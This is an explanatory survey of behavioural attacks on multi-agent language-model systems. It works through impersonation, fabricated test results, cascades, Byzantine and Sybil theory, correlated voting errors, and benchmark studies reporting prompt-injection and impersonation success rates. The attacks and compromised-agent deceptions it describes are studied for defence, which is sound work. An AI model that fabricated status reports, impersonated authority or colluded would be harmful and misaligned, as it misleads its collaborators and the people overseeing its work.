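# Behavioural attacks on multi-agent AI systems: impersonation, fabricated state and cascading failures

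## How agents work together and how one of them can attack the rest

Here, an agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps and can use tools such as files, email or a code runner. A multi-agent system is a group of two or more agents that work on one job or share one environment. Each agent has its own address, and the output of one affects the others through messages, shared state, joint decisions or delegated actions. Often one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts and decides the next step from what the others report.

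Agents in a team have to trust much of what the others tell them, and an attacker can exploit that. A compromised agent is one that serves an attacker because someone has altered its instructions, poisoned the material it reads or taken control of it from outside. It can mount a behavioural attack, which works through what it says and does to the other agents and, unlike much conventional malware, needs no flaw in their software. In impersonation, the agent pretends to be another agent, someone with authority, or a teammate doing normal work. Fabricated state is a false report or record of the work so far, such as an invented test result, that other agents act on. A cascading failure starts with one agent's error or compromise and spreads because the others repeat it and build on it.

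The concern behind research on these attacks is that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents", as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. The evidence comes from theory, controlled experiments, attacks that researchers staged on live networks of agents, and reports from deployed products. In the broadest review, *SoK*, published in September 2026, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted 197 works by where an attack starts, how it travels between agents and what damage results. (In security research, SoK is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a review that organises existing work.) They warn that a weakness demonstrated in a benchmark need not be common in deployed systems.

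### A planner, a coder, a tester and a deployer

Suppose an online shop gives four agents the job of adding a refund form. The planner, which is the orchestrator, splits the job into tasks and enters them in a shared task log that all four agents can read and write. The coder writes the form and marks its task as finished. The tester tests the code and records the result. The deployer, the only agent with credentials for the live site, publishes the form once the log shows that the tests passed.

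Reid and colleagues describe this arrangement as an orchestrator with specialised delegates, and note that the delegates generally do not see the full task. Our deployer, for example, has never read the refund code and has only the information that a log entry changed.

Commercial products already look much like this. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the documentation for an experimental feature that is off by default, describes a team lead, teammates, a shared task list and a mailbox. Tasks can depend on other tasks, and when a teammate completes one, the software automatically unblocks those that depend on it. Teammates normally start with the lead's permission settings, so if the lead runs with permission checks off, they do too. The team's view of its progress can be wrong even without an attacker. Anthropic warns that teammates sometimes fail to mark finished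 tasks as completed, and that the lead sometimes decides the team is done too early.

Components of older distributed software exchange data through rigidly defined interfaces. Agents often send each other messages in free-form language instead, as Schroeder de Witt (2025) notes in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*. This flexibility is much of their appeal, but when the tester writes to the deployer that the planner has approved a release, the message may contain nothing that ordinary software could check.

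Status reports trigger work directly. Marking a task "passed" starts the next piece of work without further discussion. Shared memory, such as summaries, plans and notes for later sessions, preserves a claim after the conversation that produced it has ended, but summarising tends to remove the claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and who changed it. Delegated authority can give an agent power that no permission table shows. Only the deployer can change the live site, but it does so based on the tester's report, so the tester has some control over when the site changes. Yang and colleagues also count the admission of new members or content, collective decisions such as votes, and the monitoring of the rest of the system as points where an attack can act.

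An attacker who controls the tester could use it for impersonation, by writing to the deployer in the planner's name or claiming that a human manager has approved the release. The tester could also keep acting diligent and send reasonable-sounding requests under its own name, which is harder to spot because the name is genuine.

The tester could fabricate state by recording a pass for tests it never ran, and the deployer would then publish a faulty form. A false failure can be just as useful to an attacker. If the tester reports that a security check breaks the refund form, the coder may remove the check even though the code worked.

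The false entry causes a cascade when other agents build on it. The planner writes in its summary that the refund form is sound, the coder builds the next feature on it, and a later session starts from that summary. By then the record may no longer name the tester, so removing the tester no longer removes the claim. Cascades can also start without an attacker. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an invented supply chain in which a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", and a purchasing agent places rush orders for 105,000. In their account, agents typically accept each other's output as a valid premise, where a person might have questioned it.

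These attacks are easy to combine. A message that is sent in the planner's name and falsely reports that all tests passed is both an impersonation and a fabrication, and it becomes a cascade once two other agents have repeated it.

### Where the attacker stands

Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker, any of which could attack the refund team. An external attacker works from outside the system by controlling something it reads, such as a web page or the documentation of a code library. This attacker relies on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads. A user-level attacker writes the original request to the planner. A member attacker controls one or more of the agents, such as the compromised tester. An infrastructure attacker controls what the agents share, such as the task log or the software that routes messages, and could change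 "failed" to "passed" even when all four agents work correctly.

Attackers in the same position can have different abilities. Two people who each control a tester may differ in whether they can write to shared memory, call tools or alter other agents' messages, so a study's result is hard to interpret unless it states which of these the attacker can do. An attacker's position can also change during an attack. If the tester starts following an outsider's hidden instructions, the outsider has effectively become a member.

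In *Shadows in the Code*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attack's success depends on whether it starts with the user or with the agents. They attacked ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentVerse, three frameworks in which agents write software together. They paired each of 40 harmless software requests with each of 12 hidden malicious functions, such as spying on the clipboard or encrypting files for ransom, for a total of 480 test cases. In one condition, a malicious user added the harmful instructions to the request. In the other, the user was honest and the profiles of some agents contained the harmful instructions. An attack succeeded if the finished program could carry out the malicious function.

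| Framework | Malicious user, honest agents | Honest user, compromised agents |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 93% | 71% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 84% |
| AgentVerse | 71% | 45% |

MetaGPT was the best of the three frameworks at resisting a malicious user but the worst at resisting attacks from its own agents. Wang and colleagues suggest that it resists malicious users better because it passes the user's request only to the first agent, while the other two frameworks broadcast it to every agent. They also suggest that AgentVerse's rounds of group discussion stop any one agent from controlling a whole phase. Both explanations are plausible, but the frameworks differ in many other ways and the experiment did not vary these features separately. The right-hand column also gives results for the most effective of seven combinations of compromised stages, which favours the attacker.

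In ChatDev, compromising the testing stage alone gave the highest success rate of all seven combinations of compromised stages, and compromising the design stage alone gave a rate near zero. But ChatDev's testing stage includes a programmer agent that can still change the code, so the compromised stage was also the last to touch the product. In MetaGPT, where the testing stage consists of a quality-assurance agent, compromising the coding stage did more damage than compromising either of the other stages alone. The same was true in AgentVerse. These results suggest that late access to the code matters more than an agent's role. Compromising every agent was not the most effective attack in any of the three frameworks, which Wang and colleagues attribute to agents hesitating between the honest task and the hidden one.

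All of these figures come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model that newer ones have since replaced. When Wang and colleagues repeated the malicious-user attack on ChatDev with twelve other models, its success rate ranged from 42% for the smallest Llama model to 88% for Claude Sonnet 4. More advanced models were usually easier to exploit.

### Two precedents

The tester in the refund team gains most by getting the deployer to use a power that the tester lacks. In computer security this is called the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code for the machine, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, and the engineers had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output.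 One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy traces the fault to "authority stemming from two sources". The compiler acted partly on the authority of the user who started it and partly on its own, and it could not state which one it was using for which file. He then considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write output files in its own directory, but the directory had no name yet when the programmers wrote that code, and some users might have good reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but that would leave every other sensitive file exposed. The engineers did add a command that let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using,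 but they soon found applications that needed more than two.

Hardy's solution is the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. A user who wants debugging output hands the compiler a capability for the destination file, so a user without one for the billing file cannot direct the output there.

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, applied the idea to language models in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, calling them "inherently confusable". SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in something like a web form, can be prevented because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model receives one run of text and predicts what comes next, so nothing inside it enforces such a boundary, and David C doubts that anyone will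 ever fully close this gap. The post therefore recommends using ordinary, predictable code to limit what the system can do. It also repeats a rule of thumb from a public exchange between two developers, that when a model processes content from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

In the refund team, the rule would prevent the deployer from deploying, because once it had read the tester's report it would have no more power than the tester. Capabilities could stop the tester from steering the deployer towards the wrong server, but they could not stop a false "passed" from triggering a deployment, because the deployer is supposed to have permission to publish. Anthropic's agent teams guard against part of the problem. The software labels messages from other agents as such, a teammate cannot give consent on the user's behalf, and an agent that was refused an action may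 not pass it to a colleague to get round the refusal. To guard against a false test result, the user would have to add a separate check, such as one that reruns the tests whenever an agent marks the task complete.

The other precedent comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) took simulated humanoid robots that had learned two-player contests and trained new opponents against them, without any access to the victims' software or sensors. In a game where a runner has to get past a blocker, the adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal blocker, after less than 3% of the training steps that the victim had received. As a control, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, which then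 won 99% of the time against the same adversary but did worse against a normal opponent. In other controls, blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of episodes. Further training against the adversary cut its win rate from 87% to around 10%, but the researchers then used the same method to find a new adversary that won at least as often as the first. These were contests between declared opponents, so they do not bear on misplaced trust between cooperating agents. They show that an attacker can defeat a trained agent purely through what it sees another agent do, and that training the victim to resist one such behaviour can leave it vulnerable to others.

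### What a success rate counts

The most common measure in this research is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. It means little unless the reader knows what the researchers counted as an attempt and as a success.

If each of five agents has a 20% chance of falling for an attack, independently of the others, the chance that all five resist is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so at least one falls in 67% of runs. All five fall in 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of runs. Researchers could honestly report 67%, 0.03% or the per-agent rate of 20% for the same experiment.

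Independence is a large assumption here, because agents in a team often run on the same model. Reid and colleagues call it "monoculture collapse" when similar agents share a weakness and fail on the same input. In the extreme case, where the five always fall or hold out together, every way of counting gives the same answer.

| What counts as success | Agents fall independently | Agents always fall together |
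|---|---|---|
| At least one of five falls | 67% | 20% |
| A majority falls | 5.8% | 20% |
| All five fall | 0.03% | 20% |
| Average share of agents that fall | 20% | 20% |

Shared weaknesses make an attacker less likely to compromise at least one agent, but over 600 times more likely to compromise them all. Real teams presumably lie somewhere between the columns, and a per-agent rate alone isn't enough to work out where. The attacker's chances also rise with the number of tries. If tries are independent, a message that works one time in five will work at least once in 89% of runs when the attacker can send it ten times.

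The choice of success condition can change a result just as much. In the refund team, a researcher might count the attack as successful when the tester writes a false entry, when the planner repeats it, when the deployer tries to publish, or only when the faulty form goes live. Yang and colleagues note that researchers who measure only the final stage cannot distinguish an attack that failed at the first agent from one that spread through several before being stopped. They want researchers to state the unit of measurement (per agent, per message, per run) and to measure the intermediate stages whenever they claim that an attack spreads.

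Wang and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o, to decide whether each finished program was malicious. They compared its judgments with those of human evaluators on 407 programs and found 86% agreement on average, ranging from 76% to 97% depending on the malicious function. Errors of that size are unlikely to account for the gap between 93% and 45%, but they would obscure a difference of a few points.

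### What 44 evaluations compared

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. They mainly asked whether each study could show that the team of agents played any part in the failure.

Suppose a poisoned file leads the refund team's tester to record a false pass in 60% of runs. The natural comparison is one agent that does all four jobs and reads the same file. If that agent makes the same error in 60% of runs, the team has only inherited the model's weakness. If it does so in 20%, working as a team has amplified the weakness. Of 21 works that studied effects of this kind, only six included a single-agent comparison. The other 15 show that an attack succeeds against a team, but not whether it would have worked as well against one agent.

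Some effects require more than one agent. Harmless fragments may become harmful only when different agents combine them, and collusion needs at least two parties. The proper test for these effects keeps the team and changes the relation between agents that is being studied, for example by cutting one line of communication. The audit found 36 works that needed such a test (some works belong to both groups), and 12 of them included one.

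*Shadows in the Code* compares frameworks, stages and models, but it doesn't test a single agent writing the same programs. Some of the 93% attack success rate for a malicious user may therefore reflect only GPT-4o-mini's tendency to write malware when the request is mixed with an innocent one.

A missing comparison is not evidence that teamwork is harmless, and the counts depend on the reviewers' judgement of which comparison each work needed. Teamwork could also reduce risk. Yang and colleagues accept that the same architecture may raise the risk in one setting and lower it in another, and Reid and colleagues mention that agents who vote can correct one another's mistakes. Six comparisons out of 21 are too few to tell whether teamwork usually raises or lowers risk.

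Thirteen of the 44 works calculate an attack success rate, but they count different events, so their rates cannot be ranked or averaged. Only 18 state exactly how many agents took part, which readers need to know to convert a per-agent rate into a per-run rate. Twenty works recorded the full course of each run, but only one stated explicitly which events depended on which. This makes claims about cascades harder to support, because a sequence of events does not by itself show that the first caused the last.

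Almost all of the tests also used closed teams. Membership stayed fixed in 42 of the 44 works, and the other two let agents create a limited number of new agents under a single administrator. These studies begin after somebody has decided who belongs to the team and whom its members trust. This is a serious gap for research on impersonation, because an attacker outside the laboratory may get in while those decisions are being made.

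## What theory says about a participant that lies

Engineers dealt with components that gave false reports long before language models existed. A faulty processor can report different values to different parts of a computer, which is harder to handle than a processor that goes silent. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presented this problem as a story about generals, some of them traitors, camped around an enemy city. A Byzantine fault now means any fault in which a participant behaves arbitrarily, for example by telling different things to different observers. A compromised agent fits that description, so the theory is a natural place to look for how many such agents a team can tolerate.

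### Three participants and one liar

The generals must act together but can communicate only by messenger. Lamport and colleagues reduce the problem to a commander who sends his lieutenants an order, "attack" or "retreat". A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

With one commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander ordered him to retreat. Lieutenant 1 now has an order to attack and a report of an order to retreat, and has to attack because the commander is loyal.

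Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 honestly reports this to Lieutenant 1. Lieutenant 1 has the same two messages as before, so he cannot tell the two situations apart and must attack again. Lieutenant 2 has an order to retreat and a report of an order to attack, so by the same reasoning he must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants therefore obey different orders. More messages do not help, because a traitor who lies consistently can still make the two situations look identical.

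A fourth general is enough to solve the problem. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant relays what he received to the other two, and each then follows the majority of the three values he holds. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still hold two true copies and one false one. If the commander sends conflicting orders, the relaying leaves all three lieutenants with the same set of values, so they make the same choice. (Where there is no majority, they retreat.)

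In general, n participants can tolerate f liars only if n ≥ 3f + 1. The proof uses the fact that three generals cannot cope with one traitor. If six participants could tolerate two liars, three generals could use the same method by each playing the parts of two participants. One traitor would control only two of the six parts, so the three generals could cope with a traitor, which contradicts that fact.

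The bound applies to unsigned messages, which let a participant misreport what someone else told it. It also assumes that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that participants can notice when a message is missing. Impersonation breaks the second assumption. If any agent can write to the task log in the planner's name, the guarantee no longer holds, even when there are few liars.

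### Seven agents with three liars

The bound requires ten participants to tolerate three liars, so a team of seven can tolerate only two. An honest majority of four to three is not enough, because liars can tell different agents different things.

Suppose the seven agents vote on whether to release some software, and the four honest ones are split evenly. The three liars tell the two who favour release that they favour it too, and tell the other two that they want to hold it back. Each honest agent then counts five votes to two for its own view, so two of them act on a decision to release the software while the other two believe the team rejected it.

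Two liars could also cause this confusion in a single round of voting, but the honest agents can undo it by relaying what they heard over further rounds until they all hold the same list of votes. No procedure can guarantee that if there are three liars. Relaying also takes many messages. When up to two of seven agents may lie, Lamport and colleagues' procedure needs 156 messages for the honest agents to agree on what just one of the seven said.

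The bound describes the worst case. A team of seven may reach agreement every time despite three clumsy liars, but it has no guarantee of doing so if the liars are more skilful.

### What signatures change

Lieutenant 2 could confuse Lieutenant 1 only because nobody could check his claim about the commander's order. If the commander signs his orders and nobody can forge his signature, Lieutenant 2 cannot invent an order to retreat. If the commander is the traitor and signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants exchange them, see his signature on both and follow the same default order. Lamport and colleagues prove that with signatures the loyal generals can agree however many traitors there are.

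That result depends on knowing when to stop waiting for a message. If messages can take an unknown time to arrive, 3f + 1 participants are needed again, even with signatures, as Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) note in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*. Setting a time limit is hard with language models because their response times vary so much. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, timed three models on competition mathematics and found that the fastest took an average of 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest 370.6. If a team set a short limit to prevent a liar from holding it up by staying silent, it would treat the slow model as faulty.

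A signature also shows only who sent a message. The compromised tester in the refund team can put a valid signature on a false "passed". Lamport and colleagues make the same point about sensors. Their method can ensure that all processors use the same reading from a faulty device, but it cannot make the reading correct, so they recommend using several separate devices. The refund team has four members, which is enough to tolerate one liar under the bound, but only one of them runs the tests. The other three could follow the protocol and agree that the tester reported a pass, even if the tests failed.

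### One attacker with many names

These results all depend on counting participants, so they assume each name belongs to a different party. In a Sybil attack, one party runs several identities that appear independent. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how hard this is to prevent.

Suppose ten honest agents on an open network use a procedure that meets the bound. An attacker who joins with four agents cannot break the guarantee, because 14 participants can tolerate four liars. An attacker with five agents can break it, because 15 participants can still tolerate only four. The attacker would need eleven agents to win a simple majority vote. If new agents cost almost nothing to create, the attacker can easily reach either number, and any other rule that counts participants fails in the same way. Signatures do not help, because each invented agent can have its own valid key.

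Douceur examined how a network could check that each identity belongs to a separate party without a trusted authority to confirm it. The network could make newcomers prove that they have their own resources, for example by solving a computational puzzle, but an attacker with fifty times the computing power of the weakest legitimate member could still pass as fifty members. Everyone would also have to solve the puzzles at the same time, or the attacker could solve them one after another under different names. Existing members could vouch for new ones, but once an attacker has enough identities to vouch for a newcomer, it can admit any number of others. Douceur concluded that a large network without an identity authority can prevent one party from posing as many only under unrealistic conditions.

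A closed team has such an authority, since the shop's owner decides which agents belong to the refund team. The problem returns when agents with different owners meet on an open network, where researchers have since staged a Sybil attack on live agents. It can also arise inside a team whose members may create new agents. Yang and colleagues point out that the malicious share of the membership can then change during a run. A guarantee that a system is safe while fewer than a third of its members lie is therefore incomplete until the designers specify who counts as a member and how new agents inherit trust.

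*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference design for systems built from agents, adopts the classical bound, provided that admission never depends on an attribute attackers can issue to themselves. As a fallback, it requires a separate authorisation before an agreement between agents can take effect. An attacker who controls too many agents can therefore disrupt coordination but cannot approve an action through their votes alone.

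### A vote of five

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the classic argument for asking several agents instead of one. If each voter is right more often than wrong and they err independently, adding voters makes the majority more reliable. For example, if five agents answer a yes-or-no question and each has an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that at least three are right is 94%.

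| The five voters | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Five honest, independent errors | 94% |
| Five honest, always err together | 80% |
| One always lies, four err independently | 82% |
| Two always lie, three err independently | 51% |
| Two always lie, three always err together | 80% |

If the five agents always err together, four of the votes add nothing. One liar removes most of the benefit of voting. With two liars, the vote is correct only if all three honest agents are right. If their errors are independent, this happens in 0.8³, or 51%, of cases, so a single honest agent, right 80% of the time, is much more reliable. Shared errors improve the result in the last row because the honest agents must be unanimous, and they are unanimously right more often when they are right on the same questions.

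Language models on a panel share many of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. If k voters have an average error correlation of r, they carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent voters. The measured correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters.

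The panel's majority was right on 72% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent voters with the same error patterns would be expected to reach about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But differences in item difficulty explained only 7% of the gap, and a similar loss of independence appeared on three other datasets.

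The size of the loss varies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies probably helps, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture. But it also found higher correlation among more accurate models, and Hossain and colleagues found strong dependence between leading judges from different providers.

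A majority vote can be less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears, because advisers' errors can be correlated. A simulation in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) used 14 advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong together about once in 20 million questions. A correlation of 0.2 raised that to about once in 2,000. None of the simulated advisers lied, so these figures give the risk of unanimous error without an attack.

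### How a cascade grows or dies out

The Byzantine bound and the voting example both treat the number of liars as fixed, but a cascade increases it. The simplest model of a cascade is a branching process, which epidemiologists use for the early stage of an outbreak. Suppose a compromised agent reaches d others, and each of them accepts its message and passes it on with probability p. Each compromised agent then compromises dp others on average.

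With d = 4 and p = 0.2, dp is 0.8. The first agent produces 0.8 new cases on average, those produce 0.64, and so on. The cascade eventually dies out, after reaching an average of 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first. In 41% of runs, it never spreads beyond the first agent.

With p = 0.3, dp is 1.2, and the expected number of new cases rises by a fifth with every step. After ten steps the total averages about 32. About 60% of these cascades still die out by chance, most of them early, while the other 40% grow without limit in the model. Attack success rates of 20% and 30% would look similar in a table, but the threshold lies between them.

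Raising the number of contacts, d, has the same effect as raising p, so a model that is ten times harder to fool gives no extra protection if the channel reaches ten times as many readers. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) applies the model to agents that trade on financial markets and share a forum. If every agent reads every post, d is the number of agents minus one. At p = 0.2, a forum with seven agents is past the threshold, since 6 × 0.2 = 1.2.

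The basic model leaves out several things that make cascades worse, including the possibility that an agent may hear the same claim from more than one colleague. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) calculates an agent's chance of being compromised as one minus the chance that it resists every compromised sender. With p = 0.2 and four such senders, that is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The formula treats the messages as independent, though an agent might grow suspicious of repetition or take it as confirmation.

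A false entry in shared memory can keep reaching new readers across sessions. If it reaches four new readers per session and each has a probability p = 0.2 of becoming a new case, it causes an average of 0.8 new cases in one session but 1.6 over two. A cascade that would die out if it spread only by message could therefore keep growing through shared memory.

Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. A small team soon runs out of agents to infect, and in the experiments of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the average number of new infections per infected agent fell below 1 as this happened. Operators can also clean compromised agents, but reinfection may undo much of that work. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects that about 95% of the population remains infected if each infected agent contacts five others per cycle, 40% of contacts succeed, and operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle.

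Independence is as doubtful here as it was in the vote. Agents that run on the same language model may all accept a message or all reject it, and then the average number of new cases is a poor guide to any one run. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives three more reasons why real groups of agents depart from the epidemic model: shared credentials, changing connections and defenders who adapt. Forecasting an outbreak from a benchmark value of p is therefore risky. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends estimating the number of new cases per case in the actual deployment.

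### Honest agents that fail to agree

Lamport and colleagues assume that a loyal general carries out his algorithm correctly, but a language model instructed to reach agreement may do something else.

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of Qwen3 models to agree on a number between 0 and 50. The agents had no stake in which number won. With no liars present, 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement, and the rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Mentioning in the prompt that liars might be present reduced the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. When the researchers added actual liars, groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number. These liars had to send everyone the same message, so they were weaker than the traitors in the theory.

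Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, gave a similar task to 15 honest agents, a group that should be able to withstand up to seven liars. In batches of ten runs, the agents agreed 60% to 90% of the time with no liars and 0% to 50% with four. The researchers then added a classical filter, ordinary code that removes the highest and lowest proposals before each agent sees the rest. With four liars, agreement rose to 90% to 100%. The test favoured the filter because the liars had instructions to push towards the extremes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a liar who stayed within the honest range could get past it.

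Both studies used small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, so their failure rates may not carry over to the strongest current models. They do show that the classical guarantee depends on following a particular procedure, not just on having enough honest members. The filter worked because code enforced part of that procedure.

### Honest agents that change their minds

A team of seven with two liars is within the bound, but if the liars persuade one honest agent to repeat their answer, three agents give the false answer, which is more than the bound allows. The classical theory doesn't cover this case because it assumes that honest participants stay honest.

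*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that agents based on language models are more sceptical of erroneous messages than traditional agents, and that weighting votes by confidence worked well even when six out of seven agents (85.7%) were faulty. But a lying agent can also misstate its confidence, and Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the same method with liars that always claimed to be completely certain.

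In one test, four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol were grouped with three liars. Before any discussion, the honest agents answered every problem in a set of competition mathematics correctly. After six rounds of confidence-weighted discussion, they answered 10% correctly. If the agents had voted without talking, the honest ones would have won every vote by four to three. The weighting rule probably did more damage than persuasive argument, since it gave the liars' answers the most influence.

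Lee and colleagues then had each agent grade the answers it received and discard up to three that scored worse than its own. The honest agents' accuracy fell only to 93%. That is still slightly worse than if they had not talked, but weaker agents can gain from discussion. In a team of strong and weak small models with one liar, the weak models improved from 43% to 60% on one mathematics benchmark under this rule. The method depends on agents recognising wrong answers, which is easier in mathematics than in much of the work people give them. The experiments also tested only one strategy for the liars.

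Ruan and colleagues measured how often agents change their answers when no agent lies. After seeing other agents' work, a small Llama model changed its decision on 64 of 100 general-knowledge questions, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 79%. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, changed its decision on one in 100. Changing its answers so readily helped the small model when the other agents were honest, but it could also make the model easier to mislead if one of them lied.

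A majority in one round may also disappear in the next. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, three agents first answer 17, 17 and 13, then answer 13, 17 and 13 after comparing their reasoning. Classical agreement protocols make a value permanent once a majority accepts it, so they would have settled on the wrong answer, 17. Ruan and colleagues propose waiting until agreement is stable, but their protocol assumes that a faulty agent stops responding and never lies.

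### Tasks with no single right answer

The generals also want to prevent a few traitors from making them adopt a bad plan. Lamport and colleagues do not define a bad plan, but they argue that a majority vote is good enough, because a few traitors can change its result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and then neither option can be called bad. This reasoning is weak for a team deciding whether to publish code. Honest agents may be evenly divided because a flaw in the code is hard to see, and publishing it could still be a serious mistake.

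Many tasks have no fixed set of options. Classical protocols check whether values are identical, but two honest agents can express the same conclusion in different words. Xu and colleagues tried to measure agreement in meaning. They converted each agent's answer, including its reasons, into a point in a mathematical space and kept only the answers close to one another. The honest answers were too scattered for this to work. One in ten lay more than 0.99 radians from the centre of the honest group, while malicious answers with the same verdict but corrupted reasoning typically lay between 0.58 and 0.85 radians away. A filter strict enough to exclude the attackers would also have excluded many honest agents. Requiring a tighter output format reduced the honest scatter by a factor of twenty, and the attacks then stood out.

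Xu and colleagues also found a weakness in their own protocol. Eight honest agents voted five to three that the evidence for a claim was insufficient. Two liars joined the three who thought the evidence supported it, which produced a tie. The protocol's published tie-break rule favoured "support", so the liars could know in advance that a tie would be enough. The system then issued a valid certificate for the view that most honest agents had rejected. Two liars among ten agents is well within the classical bound, and the protocol satisfied every theorem its designers had stated.

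## Experiments on impersonation

The Byzantine bound assumes that the receiver of a message knows who sent it. In teams of language models, the sender is often uncertain. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that agents often identify each other by role descriptions and the course of the conversation, whereas older distributed systems use cryptographic proof. Anyone who can write into the conversation can then pose as someone else.

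An attacker can imitate a name, a position of authority, or a teammate's usual manner. In the refund team, the deployer could check something in each case but would have to take the rest on trust.

| What the attacker imitates | Example | What the deployer can check | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name or credential | A release order in the planner's name | Whether the planner's key signed the order, if agents have keys | That nobody has stolen the key or compromised the planner |
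| A position of authority | A claim that a human manager has approved the release | Whether the approval appears in a record that the sender cannot edit | The whole claim, if no such record exists |
| The normal manner of a teammate | A routine handoff from the tester, under its own name | Whether the tests pass when someone reruns them | That the tester is acting in good faith |

Ordinary software can verify a signature or look up an approval before a language model reads the message, but it has no similar check for how a teammate behaves, because the compromised tester's handoffs, review requests and status messages come from the right address, in the usual format and at the expected time.

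### Users who claim authority

In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested six attacks on five teams of four agents, one each for news, education, finance, healthcare and law. The legal team, for example, has agents for research, case analysis, drafting and compliance. Each field has 20 harmless tasks and ten cases of each attack, which makes 300 attack cases in total. The agents' 211 tools are simulated, and some are harmful by design, such as one that boosts articles meant to provoke outrage.

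The researchers tested ten models, from GPT-4 and GPT-4o to open models with 8 billion parameters. They used three arrangements from the AutoGen framework. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator assigns the work; in Round Robin, the agents take turns in a fixed order; and in Swarm, each agent chooses which goes next. They also tested seven of the models in two arrangements from another framework, CrewAI.

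In direct prompt injection, the user's request ends with an order to drop the task and use a harmful tool. In indirect prompt injection, a similar order is hidden in a tool's output. The other attacks involve impersonation, a Byzantine agent that returns false or useless results, two agents that collude, and two agents that contradict each other. The table gives average success rates across the ten models in AutoGen.

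| Attack | Magentic-One | Round Robin | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Direct prompt injection | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| Byzantine agent | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Contradicting agents | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Colluding agents | 4% | 13% | 3% |

In an early version of the benchmark, Kavathekar and colleagues used five models and 250 attack cases, and impersonation succeeded 73% of the time. In the later version, its average success rate is 78% to 82% in AutoGen, and 67% and 61% in the two CrewAI arrangements. Much of the difference between the frameworks comes from one model, Llama 3.1 8B, which refused most of these requests in CrewAI.

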